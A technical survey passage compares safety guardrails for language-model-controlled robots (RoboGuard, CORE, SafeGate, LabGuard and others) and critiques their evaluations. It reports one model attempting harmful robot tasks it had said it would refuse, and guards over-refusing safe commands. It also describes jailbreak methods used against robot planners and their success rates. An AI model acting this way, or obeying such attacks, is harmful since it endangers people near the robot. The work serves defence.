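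Meng and Kress-Gazit write the assumption that obstacles stay still as a formula, but they do not list accurate tracking as an assumption. Such omissions seem to be common. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about protecting systems while they run.

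The researchers extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, looking for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume". They sorted them using grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which the categories come from the material and are not fixed beforehand. An assumption could have several labels, so the shares below are of 637 labels:

| Type of assumption | Share |
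|---|---|
| Modelling, such as how the system is simplified and whether the model is accurate | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as the environment, people and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical, such as motor limits, timing and starting conditions | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the labels, but perception assumptions had a smaller share among safety guarantees than among feasibility or performance guarantees. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare for every type of guarantee, because most papers treated a network as just another mathematical function. The perception contracts described earlier are an exception.

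The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because sorting assumptions takes judgement, and two people independently labelled only 10–20% of the sample. The survey also left out papers without a clear guarantee, and its broadest label, for simplifications of the system, may include some assumptions about sensors. Li and colleagues add that page limits may explain some omissions, so an assumption missing from a paper may still have been tested on the robot.

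## RoboGuard: turning safety rules into constraints on a language model's plan

The factory robot works from formulas that engineers wrote for a handful of known objects in one room. Engineers can't write such formulas in advance for a robot that takes orders in ordinary language and enters unfamiliar buildings. Its owner can give it only general rules, such as "avoid hazardous areas", and a program has to work out which areas are hazardous.

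Whether a robot's action is safe depends on the scene. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is safe over a mug but not over somebody's hand. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), which Pappas co-wrote for Science Robotics, argues that robots need safety guardrails that take account of context. A chatbot can refuse to explain bomb-making in any setting, but a robot has to judge even an innocent-sounding request against what is in the room.

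RoboGuard is an earlier attempt by five of the same researchers to build such a guardrail. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2026) place it between a language model that plans and the robot that carries out the plan.

### From a rule to a formula

The robot keeps a map as a graph whose nodes are regions and objects. The links show which regions connect and where each object is. The planner proposes a list of actions on these nodes, such as *goto* for a region or *inspect* for an object.

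RoboGuard's first stage uses a second language model, the grounding model, which receives the safety rules, the map and the list of possible actions, but never the user's prompt. A prompt that causes the planner to produce a harmful plan therefore doesn't reach the grounding model. For each rule, the grounding model writes out its reasoning and then one or more temporal-logic formulas. The second stage is an ordinary program that checks the plan against the formulas.

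Suppose the tea robot has the rule "stay away from hazardous areas", and its map shows two ways from the first corridor to room 12. The short one leads through a node called *construction_area* and the long one through *corridor_2*. The rule then passes through these steps:

1. The grounding model picks out the construction area as hazardous and writes □¬goto(construction_area), which reads "never go to the construction area".
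2. The planner proposes goto(corridor_1), goto(construction_area), goto(room_12).
3. The program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the plan one action at a time. The second action puts it in a rejecting state, so the plan fails.
4. The closest safe plan replaces that one action: goto(corridor_1), goto(corridor_2), goto(room_12).

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues describe the second stage as following the user's wishes as far as safety permits, which would mean producing the plan in step 4. However, their algorithm returns the original plan only if it satisfies the formulas. Otherwise it returns just the formulas, without repairing the plan. Some other component then has to find the longer route, and the formula alone doesn't ensure that it will, because a robot that never leaves the kitchen also satisfies the formula.

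Another weakness of the formula is that it restricts which actions appear in the plan, not where the robot drives. According to its description, *goto* searches the graph for the most efficient path to its target. The one-step plan goto(room_12) passes the check because it doesn't refer to the construction area, but the most efficient path runs through that area. An engineer could fix this by also removing forbidden regions from the path search.

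Rules about time have a similar problem. To stop the robot from blocking an exit, the researchers suggest formulas of the form

□(goto(exit) → ◇¬goto(exit))

The formula requires that after going to the exit, the robot eventually does something other than go to the exit. This rules out a plan that ends with the robot parked in the doorway. But a plan in which the robot goes to the exit and then inspects the door satisfies the formula, even though the robot may still be in the way.

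### The evaluation

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. They tested it on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including driving into a person, blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone. They phrased the request for each behaviour in ten ways, which gave 70 requests. They ran every request in a small indoor, a large indoor and an outdoor setting, for 210 runs per type of attack. A real robot had built the maps of these settings, and the researchers varied them at random.

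Some attacks were direct requests for the behaviour. Others placed the request in a fictional story, or used a language model to rewrite it repeatedly until the planner complied. In the hardest tests, this automated attacker targeted the guarded robot and could adjust to the guard's responses.

| Type of attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
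| Fictional framing | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated rewriting | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated, sees whether the guard accepted the plan | – | 2.5% |
| Automated, also sees the map and the guard's formulas | – | 5.2% |

The first row shows that the planner's own training is enough against people who ask openly. That training is nearly useless against the other attacks, where the guard makes a very large difference. The last row matters more for a product that attackers can study at length, and 5.2% is still low. However, the automated attacker had only five rounds to improve each prompt, and it might do better with more.

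RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks, such as finding a place to sit, counting chairs or checking whether a door was closed. None of these tasks required the robot to approach a person, so a guard that banned all approaches to people would have passed too. In a smaller test with rules for disaster response, RoboGuard did let the robot go to the people in the scene to assess their injuries, but the rules on harm and privacy did not apply there.

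Far fewer attacks succeeded when the grounding model reasoned in writing before it wrote formulas. In the office-building maps, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 12.8% without the written reasoning and 25.7% when the grounding model's output was also made more random. The planner and the grounding model were both GPT-4o, released in 2024. A current model would probably write better formulas, but attackers using one would also write better attacks.

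Each check takes one query to the language model and about 4,300 tokens (pieces of text), which is 8 to 21% of what the adaptive attackers used per attack. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues count this difference as an extra burden on attackers. The comparison favors the guard, since an attacker can stop once one prompt works, while the guard has to run for as long as the robot does. They also conclude that the guard is light enough for the robot's control loop, but that depends on the delay in seconds, which a token count doesn't measure.

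They then put the system on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. All 35 automated attacks succeeded without the guard, and none did with it. With only 35 attempts, the attacks' true success rate against the guard could still be about 8%, so this doesn't show that the guard works better on a real robot than in simulation.

### RoboGuard as a contract

The guarantee is that the robot carries out no plan that breaks a safety rule. It depends on at least four assumptions:

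| Assumption | Example of a failure | Checked during execution? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the hazard | Nobody wrote a rule about hot drinks | No |
| The map is correct | The camera misses a person | No, although the map is updated |
| The grounding model translates the rules faithfully | It treats a hammer as a tool and not as a possible weapon | No |
| Actions do only what their names suggest | *goto* takes a shortcut through a forbidden region | No |

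RoboGuard checks only whether the plan satisfies the formulas. The researchers prove that this step works correctly, but as with Rashid's verified monitor, the proof covers the part that was least likely to fail. They attribute the remaining failures to the grounding model, which sometimes missed a constraint, and the hammer is one of their examples.

None of these failures gives a visible sign that the contract no longer holds. If the grounding model omits a formula, the guard approves an unsafe plan that the formula would have ruled out, just as it would a safe one. Comparing the formulas with those from a second grounding model could reveal the omission, but two copies of the same model would tend to omit the same formulas.

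RoboGuard depends on an accurate map because it permits any action that its constraints don't forbid. In one trial on the Jackal, an attacker told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the camera detected someone, RoboGuard generated a new formula and blocked the approach. This worked because the robot detected the person at a distance and RoboGuard ran again in time. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would cause safety failures, and that preventing them requires safeguards on perception.

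The method also needs a plan made of named actions. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models have moved from choosing skills to writing robot programs and, in 2026, to issuing low-level commands directly. A formula about the action *goto* can't be checked against a stream of wheel speeds, whereas a forbidden area of the floor means the same thing whichever program is driving the robot.

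### Turning an instruction into a region

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a system that lets a user give a robot safety instructions while it drives, such as "don't go under the standing desk". GPT-4o translates each instruction into a short form with fields for the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep, and the maximum forward and turning speeds. Two vision networks then find the object in the camera image. One recognises almost any object by name but outlines it poorly, while the other outlines objects accurately but doesn't name them. The system combines their outputs and projects the result onto a floor map.

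A safety filter enforces the constraints at every control step. It simulates 50 command sequences, scores each by its smallest safety margin over the next few moments, and refines the best one. The score is similar to the robustness of an STL formula. If the planner's command leaves enough margin, the robot follows it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a safer one.

The rule "Be careful near the stairs" becomes the constraint that the robot must be far from the stairs or moving slowly. As with robustness, the margin of an "or" is the larger of its two parts' margins. Suppose "near" means within 1 m and "slowly" means at most 0.5 m/s. At 0.8 m from the stairs and 0.3 m/s, the distance margin is −0.2 and the speed margin is 0.2, so the robot complies because the larger margin is positive. At the same distance and 0.6 m/s, the margins are −0.2 and −0.1. Both are negative, so the filter has to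 slow the robot down.

Feng and colleagues tested 22 instructions in simulated homes, gardens and halls, with five runs each. Their percentages work out to three violations in 110 runs, compared with 75 for a filter that only avoided collisions. The robot reached its goal without a violation in about 85% of runs. It did worst on hints such as "fruits can fall from the trees". It stayed safe in all ten of those runs but finished only six because it was too cautious. The simulations had perfect position estimates and noise-free sensors. The system also obeyed the instruction about the standing desk on a real TurtleBot in a cluttered office, but this demonstration covered only that instruction.

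In the translation step, GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user to clarify in the other eight, so it never silently produced a wrong constraint. RoboGuard lacks this useful property. However, the translation step depends on a person to notice the hazard and answer questions.

There is no proof that the filter will keep the robot safe. It checks only a random sample of commands over a short horizon, so it can miss a safe one. Feng and colleagues argue that this rarely matters because a slow robot can stop within a few steps. Their argument is reasonable for their static rooms, but less reasonable for a corridor with people.

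### CORE: finding the hazards without being told

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that doesn't need a person to point out hazards. A vision-language model uses images from the robot's camera to identify which parts of the scene are safe or unsafe, describing them using only four relations: on, near, around and between. For a wet floor sign it should produce "around the sign", and for a row of traffic cones "between the cones", since a robot could otherwise easily drive through the gaps.

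The rest of the process is mechanical:

1. A segmentation network marks the named objects in the image, and the program widens or joins the marked areas according to the relation.
2. A depth camera projects the safe and unsafe pixels onto a grid of cells, each 0.2 m wide.
3. Each cell counts how often it appeared safe and how often unsafe. With three safe sightings and one unsafe, the estimated probability that it is safe is 3/4. The robot may enter cells that score at least 1/2.
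4. The distance to the edge of the permitted area serves as a control barrier function, and a filter limits the robot's commands accordingly.

The simulated tests took place in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential street. In half of the 60 runs, the robot's goal led it into a hazard. In the other half, its route was safe and the filter had to let the robot proceed.

| Source of the safety rules | Hazard avoided | Safe route completed | Total |
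|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 96.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| Language model that writes rules before seeing the scene | 16.6% | 93.3% | 55.0% |
| Collision avoidance only | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

The third row is the strongest evidence for the argument about context. That model received the same explanation of how to write rules but no information about the scene, so it could produce only generic rules, such as avoiding hazard signs.

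CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs on a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot. In one of the four failures, the model was too cautious. In the other three, the system failed to detect an object or put the constraint in the wrong place, which better reasoning about safety would not have prevented.

CORE also has a probabilistic guarantee, which covers a type of assumption that RoboGuard does not examine. The filter works only if the system identifies each hazard before the robot enters it. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues use the model's accuracy on test images to estimate how likely it is to detect a hazard at each look, and they derive a bound that at least 90% of trips stay safe. A delivery robot that makes 20 trips a day could enter a hazard twice a day without violating this bound.

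Even this depends on how many images the model can process. It takes 4.1 seconds per image, and the calculation assumes that the first 4 m are clear. Over that distance, the model can process about one image at 1 m/s and about two at 0.5 m/s. CORE failed to avoid a hazard twice in simulation, both times because the model recognised it late and produced the right rule only after the robot needed it. Extra images are also of limited help, because a sign that the model misses in one image is probably hard to recognise in the next. The researchers allow for this by using cautious detection rates and setting aside a share of the risk for scenes where detection fails completely.

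The 93% success rate in simulation, which the paper treats as support for the bound, comes from 28 successes in 30 runs and is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 20%. The images used to estimate the detection rate came from the same experimental setup, so the bound may not hold in a different building.

### FORTRESS: a fallback that avoids hazards

Semantic hazards matter for fallbacks too. A drone can't simply stop when a monitor raises an alarm, and the nearest flat roof where it could land may be on fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which deals with the delay of large models by doing the slow reasoning before the alarm.

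While the robot works normally, a vision-language model marks possible places to go, such as empty roofs, and another model lists things that could go wrong, such as "near human", "high temperature" or "worker injury". After an alarm, the system queries neither model. It describes the objects around each point on a possible route and uses a small, fast network to measure how close the description is in meaning to each item on the list. If the description is too close to any item, the planner treats the point as an obstacle. In a test with ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction, a person and a ladder each counted as safe, but a person on a ladder matched "worker injury".

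The threshold for "too close" comes from conformal prediction on descriptions of safe scenes. An engineer might set it so that at most 5% of these scenes count as dangerous under any one item. This limits false alarms but not missed hazards, which are the more serious error. False alarms can also add up over a list of ten items.

Ganai and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe scenes and the share of dangerous scenes that the system classifies correctly. The best network scored 97% on invented scenes for boats, 90% for cars and 90% on the ANYmal data, but it was a different network each time. The one that scored 97% for boats scored 73% on the real robot, where asking the language model o3-mini about each scene gave 87%. An engineer has to choose one network before deployment, so the best scores overstate the advantage in accuracy.

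The speed advantage is clearer. On the drone's own computer, judging the scene took 0.011 seconds, compared with about three seconds for o3-mini. Planning the route took another 1.28 seconds on average, during which a drone flying at 3 m/s would travel nearly 4 m. In a simulated city, FORTRESS found a safe plan for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. One alternative method flew too close to hazards such as a rooftop party, and another avoided every object and often found no route.

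FORTRESS assumes that a separate monitor raises the alarm in time. It also keeps a fixed distance from each hazard, 4 m in the simulated city, which may be too little for a fire in strong wind.

### Several guards, one camera

RoboGuard can forbid a robot to inspect somebody, a rule that is hard to express as a region on the floor, while CORE could keep the robot out of the construction area when *goto* takes the short route. Robey and colleagues recommend combining defences in this way, and co-author Hamed Hassani says that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". According to Penn Engineering, they propose explicit written rules for the AI model, checks at several stages of the robot, and training data with safety information.

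Guards that share a camera can still fail together, as camera-based modules can in fog. If the camera misses a person in a dim corridor, RoboGuard generates no formula for that person and CORE generates no region, so both let the robot through. A laser scanner that stops the robot before any obstacle would still protect the person without needing to recognise what the obstacle is, but it would not help with a wet floor.

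## SafeGate: a safety contract compiled for each command

SafeGate compiles a new contract from each user request, whereas RoboGuard derives its formulas from general rules and a map without reading the request. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* gives two reasons for starting from the request: a fixed set of constraints covers only the dangers its author thought of, and a plainly dangerous command should never reach a planner.

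### From command to decision

SafeGate has six stages. The first three decide whether the robot may attempt the command at all.

In stage 1, a language model looks for hazards. It first considers the command alone, then adds the scene, then adds what the system knows about the person. At each of these three levels it goes through four categories of hazard, which gives twelve combinations. One of the researchers' examples is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", for which the hazards might be:

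| Category | Possible hazard |
|---|---|
| Physical | The coffee burns her |
| Psychological | The robot frightens her by coming up from behind |
| Operational | The gripper can't hold a full cup level |
| Consequential | The robot leaves the cup at the edge of a table, and a toddler later pulls it down |

For each hazard, the model records the severity, whether the robot could prevent it, and a confidence level. It also lists missing information, such as the daughter's age, and marks whatever is critical to the decision.

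Stage 2 matches each hazard to a template from a library. The researchers wrote the templates by hand, drawing on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. A template contains conditions that would prevent the hazard, with blanks for the objects and people involved.

Stage 3 is an ordinary program that goes down the following list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that the robot can't prevent.
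2. Ask the user if nobody knows whether a severe hazard is preventable.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template, until the user adds one.
4. Ask the user if critical information is missing.
5. Ask the user if the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

A fixed order has an advantage over adding up risk scores. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) describes a similar gate that uses a weighted total. If the robot's destination isn't on its map, the command may score 0.9 for that problem and zero for everything else, for a total of only 0.36. That would lead to a question instead of a refusal, so this gate also needs limits on the individual scores.

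SafeGate always makes the same decision from the same hazard report, but a language model writes the report. If the model leaves out the danger of burns, the first five lines don't apply, and the program authorises the command with a contract that doesn't mention burns. The same team's earlier system, *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025), had a similar default. Its language model checks each command against the norms of society, the organisation and the individual, and permits it if none of them forbids it. SafeGate's main improvement at this stage is that it can ask a question.

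### A contract for hot coffee

Suppose SafeGate asks how old the daughter is and learns that she is nine. The model now judges the risk of burns to be preventable, and the gate authorises the command. Stage 4 fills in the blanks in the templates and combines their conditions into a contract with three parts. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions describe dangers that must never arise. If the plan is to grab the cup, go to the living room and put the cup on the table, the contract might look like this:

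| Part | Condition | When the monitor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | If the robot is holding the cup, the lid is on | After every action |
| Guard | The table has free space away from its edge | Before putting the cup down |
| Abort condition | The robot is holding the cup and someone is within 0.5 m | Before and after every action |

Let *s*₀ be the starting state and *s*ᵢ the state after action *i*. Every invariant must be true and every abort condition false in every *s*ᵢ. A guard on action *i* must be true in *s*ᵢ₋₁. An abort condition is logically the negation of an invariant, but in practice the monitor also checks it before each action.

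The planner receives the contract as instructions in plain English. In stage 5, before the robot moves, a program uses the Z3 solver to simulate the resulting plan symbolically. If the cup has no lid at the start, the state after the first action breaks the invariant, and the planner has to add a step that puts the lid on. If several repairs fail, SafeGate rejects the command after all. Stage 6 checks the same conditions while the robot works.

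Two details look weak. Stage 4 checks that every condition uses terms from a fixed vocabulary, but an unknown term produces only a warning, so a contract could apparently include a condition that no program can evaluate. The contract also doesn't separate assumptions from guarantees. The robot is responsible for keeping the lid on, but its distance from the girl also depends on her. If she runs up to the robot, the monitor reports the same violation as if the robot had driven up to her.

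### The 230-task benchmark

The researchers compiled 230 commands for assistance, navigation and manipulation. The percentages they report correspond to 83 safe, 100 unsafe and 46 ambiguous commands. These total 229, so one command seems to be missing. The right response to an ambiguous command is to ask for more information.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
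|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Can't defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Can't defer |

SafeGate was the only system that blocked every unsafe command and still authorised more than 90% of the safe ones. Because the test included 100 unsafe commands, the true rate at which SafeGate authorises unsafe commands could still be about 3%.

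SELP is an odd choice for this comparison because Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed it to make a planner follow complicated orders, such as visiting rooms in a particular sequence. A language model paraphrases the user's command 20 times and translates each paraphrase into ten temporal-logic formulas. SELP groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and takes its formula from the largest group. While the planner writes its plan, a program sets an action's probability to zero if taking that action would make the formula impossible to satisfy. In one example, the planner gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, but going there would violate the formula, so the planner chooses B.

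Wu and colleagues define safety as compliance with the user's command, so a robot that throws a knife at someone when told to is acting safely by their definition. The 26% therefore measures something SELP was not designed to do, and the SafeGate paper notes that SELP assumes harmless commands. On the safe commands, SafeGate authorised 77 and SELP 71, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.109).

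The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative, because SafeGate uses GPT-4o too. Both blocked all the unsafe commands, but GPT-4o on its own also deferred on 40 of the 83 safe ones. A robot that asked a question before carrying out nearly half of its safe commands would be tiresome to use, so this is an advantage for SafeGate.

The results for ambiguous commands favour GPT-4o alone, which deferred on 42 of the 46, while SafeGate deferred on 13. The researchers explain that SafeGate authorises the ambiguous commands it can resolve by structured reasoning. But they labelled these commands as needing a question, and they don't report how many of the other 33 SafeGate authorised and how many it rejected. Some of SafeGate's advantage on safe commands may come from asking less often.

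A current model might also need less help. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026), GPT-6 Astra received an instruction and pictures of the scene, and had to answer whether it would carry the instruction out. It declined all 15 hazardous requests and none of the 15 harmless ones. The hazardous requests covered only three tasks with obvious dangers, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, so they were probably easier than those in SafeGate's benchmark. However, when the same model controlled a robot arm and nobody asked it that question, it attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. This is a good argument for some kind of gate, even if it is only that one question.

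### Thirty simulated scenarios

Another test of SafeGate used 30 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. In ten, the danger came from combining individually harmless elements. Ten lacked essential information, such as what was in a bottle. In the other ten, the robot could complete the action safely but would leave a hazard behind. SafeGate blocked all 30. RoboGuard authorised 28, and SELP authorised all ten with missing information.

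All 30 scenarios were hazardous, so a program that refuses every command would have matched SafeGate's score. The paper also defines its measure as the share of executed tasks that crash the simulator, but seems to report the share of tasks authorised. SafeGate executed no tasks, so its score is undefined under the stated definition.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, propose a better test, which pairs one command with two machine states that require opposite answers and counts the pair as correct only if both answers are right. For example, "set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the light beam guarding the machine is clear, but not when something is blocking it. Without information about the machine's state, one language model allowed every command and scored 34%, while another denied every command and scored 66%. The scores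 differed only because more of the cases were unsafe, and neither model got any of the 15 pairs right. SafeGate's main benchmark includes safe commands, so a system that refused everything would not score well on it. But a system could still score well by reacting to words like "knife", and a paired test would reveal this.

### Why RoboGuard's scores differ so much

In its own evaluation, RoboGuard let through 2.3% of automated attacks, and 5.2% when the attacker could see both its formulas and the robot's map. In SafeGate's benchmark it authorised 39% of unsafe commands. The two tests measure different abilities:

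| | RoboGuard's evaluation | SafeGate's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | Attempts to trick the planner into one of seven harmful behaviours | Commands with many kinds of hazard |
| Input | A plan and a map built by a robot | A command and a written description of the scene |
| Safety rules | Three, on harm, privacy and hazardous areas | Not listed |
| Safe tasks | 10, all allowed | 83, of which RoboGuard allowed 62 |

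The evaluation in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* mainly tests whether someone who deceives the planner can also get past a guard that never reads the prompt. RoboGuard's three rules closely fit the seven behaviours. The benchmark commands involve no deception, but the guard has to recognise that an ordinary errand is dangerous. RoboGuard's rules don't mention hot drinks or unlabelled bottles, so it is not surprising that it does worse on them.

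In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, a third team (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) got results much closer to RoboGuard's own. They tested RoboGuard on attacks based on the original 70 requests and on 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless tasks with a harmful one. RoboGuard let through 5.7% of the first set and 9.3% of the second, compared with 2.9% and 5.2% for SafePlan. The team did not test SafeGate. The SafeGate paper doesn't list the rules RoboGuard was given, so readers can't tell how much of the 39% is due to the rules and how much to the method.

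Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that RoboGuard accepted to a wrong or incomplete formula. In one case, the instruction was to leave an oven running with its door open, and the grounding model wrote a formula that forbade switching the oven off. They also found that RoboGuard and SafePlan handled fewer than 20% of the mixed instructions correctly, often because they refused the harmless part along with the harmful one. SafeGate also gives one decision per command, and its researchers leave repairing unsafe commands to future work. Taheri and colleagues' own system, RuleGraph, let no attack through in either test. Like SafeGate's zero result, this result comes from a team testing its own system, partly on tasks it wrote, so it may not carry over to other commands.

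### What happens between two checks

The benchmark covers only stages 1 to 3. The researchers tested the contracts and the monitor on a real robot, but they give no counts and report only that the invariants provided "a useful runtime shield". Without a measurement of how well the contracts work, we can examine only their design.

The monitor checks its conditions before and after each action, but not during it. Going to the living room is a single action, which takes 20 seconds if the room is 10 m away and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s. If the lid falls off after two seconds, the monitor detects it 18 seconds later. If the girl comes within 0.5 m of the robot on the way and then runs off, the monitor never detects it. By comparison, the decision module in SOTER's sample code runs every 0.15 seconds. An engineer could shorten the time between checks to two seconds by dividing the trip into one-metre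 steps.

The monitor also depends on an accurate snapshot of the scene. If the vision system misclassifies an open cup as closed, the invariant appears to hold. Taukoor and colleagues prove that no program can judge a command correctly in every state if the answer depends on a state it can't observe, and they argue that the state has to come from validated sources. Even correct information is not always enough for a language model. With the rules and the machine's state in the prompt, the best of the four models they tested solved 13 of the 15 pairs and the worst solved none. An ordinary program that applied the rules solved all 15, though the same rules had defined the right answers. These results support SafeGate's use of ordinary programs for the final checks.

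### When halting is dangerous

SafeGate's monitor halts the robot after any violation and then rejects every further action. Suppose the girl comes to meet the robot and is standing 0.4 m away when it reaches the living room. The abort condition is true, so the robot stops next to her with hot coffee in its gripper. Backing away or putting the cup down would be safer, but the monitor rejects both.

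*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous systems, treats stopping as a decision with its own risks. A robot lifting a patient, for example, should return the patient to a supported position before stopping. Only a breach of a hard safety limit may call for cutting the power immediately. *ARC-2* also notes that the EU AI Act requires a stop procedure that brings a system to a halt "in a safe state".

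What counts as a safe state depends on the robot. *Physical AI* notes that a legged robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride, and lists the three kinds of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1:

- **Category 0:** cut the power immediately.
- **Category 1:** stop under control, then cut the power.
- **Category 2:** stop under control and keep the power on.

SafeGate's researchers don't specify which of these they mean by a halt. The choice matters a great deal for a humanoid, which collapses without power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore defines the safe state as standing in balance. Even a controlled stop works only from some positions, so *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a monitor to predict whether the robot would stay upright if someone pressed the emergency button now.

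It makes sense that the planner can't undo a halt, since the planner may have caused the violation. The humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* also stays locked after a stop, but an operator can remove the cause and reset it. The SafeGate paper describes no reset. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of responses for a robot that has no safe action left: stop, retrace the last movements to a state with safe options, plan again with a wider search, and finally call a human operator. SafeGate could keep the planner locked out and still permit a few actions that engineers have verified in advance, such as putting down whatever the robot is holding.

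### LabGuard: monitors compiled from laboratory rules

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, avoid both the long gaps between checks and the permanent halt. Their system turns a laboratory's written safety rules into monitors before the robot starts work. A fine-tuned language model translates each rule into a form with six fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), the fields are:

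| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination doesn't already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

A compiler then selects a ready-made check for that type of constraint and fills in the details. At every control step, the monitors for the current action check it against the state of the laboratory, then pass, modify or block it. No language model runs during execution. If the monitors block an action, the controller can propose another.

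The compiler rejects any form it can't turn into a working monitor, which is stricter than SafeGate's warning. But a rejected rule provides no protection until someone corrects the translation.

LabGuard's main result is that its full translator reduced unsafe events to 23.8%, from 39.5% when the language model translated the rules before fine-tuning. Both figures are for robots with monitors, so they don't show the effect of adding monitors. Translating the rules with simple keyword patterns resulted in 34.2%, which was better than the model before fine-tuning.

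Yang and colleagues also replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios:

| How the rules were translated | Unsafe scenarios caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 34 of 70 | 9 of 30 |
| LabGuard | 41 of 70 | 7 of 30 |
| Correct translations by people | 54 of 70 | 4 of 30 |

Better translation could therefore catch 13 more scenarios. The remaining 16 need kinds of checks that LabGuard doesn't have, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat. SafeGate's template library has the same limitation, but SafeGate defers when it identifies a hazard that has no template.

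In simulated laboratory tasks, the monitors intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps and did not reduce the robot's success rate. The violation counts from these runs are less useful because LabGuard counted the violations itself, so the counts omit any it failed to detect. Yang and colleagues used a separate check for a pouring task designed to provoke accidents. Violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run, and the success rate rose from 10% to 40%. Most of this improvement came from a filter on the arm's position and speed, which reduced violations to 0.9 on its own. That filter uses fixed limits and needs no translated rules, so the written rules added fairly little in this test.

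## WAtcher: checking a policy that has no separate layers

SafeGate and LabGuard check named actions, such as "go to the living room" or "pour". Many newer robots never produce them. A vision-language-action model is a single neural network that takes in camera images, an instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three usual parts: an image encoder, a language model that combines the images with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into commands. Most learn by imitating demonstrations, and many output a chunk of commands at once instead of one at a time.

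If such a model drove the tea robot, a filter could still limit the wheel speeds, but there would be no separate planner for the planning contract to apply to. The network's internal signals contain useful information, but they are long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, and retraining changes them.

A monitor can check only the input, the proposed commands and the outcome. A gate like SafeGate's can examine the instruction before the robot moves, and a program can compare the commands with joint limits and known obstacles. The outcome is harder to check because it has to be predicted before any harm occurs. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) predicts the camera images that would follow from a proposed action, then uses a small network to score the risk.

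### When a planner still names the skill

Some robots keep a planner above their learned skills, which can state what must stay true while a skill runs. In *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a language model chooses the next skill and writes its constraints. If the robot has picked up a box and the next skill is to go to a table, the constraint is "robot holds box". A vision-language model checks every 0.2 seconds whether the constraint holds. If the check fails, the robot abandons the skill and the language model plans again. SafeGate's monitor, which checks only between actions, would not detect a dropped box until the robot reached the table.

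Guo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm whose gripper had a 30% chance of dropping its block each second. DoReMi took 3.3 seconds on average to place the block, compared with 4.0 for a system that checked only at the end of each skill. In the hardest stacking task, with random drops and placement errors of up to 3 cm, DoReMi succeeded in 55% of runs and the other system in 34%.

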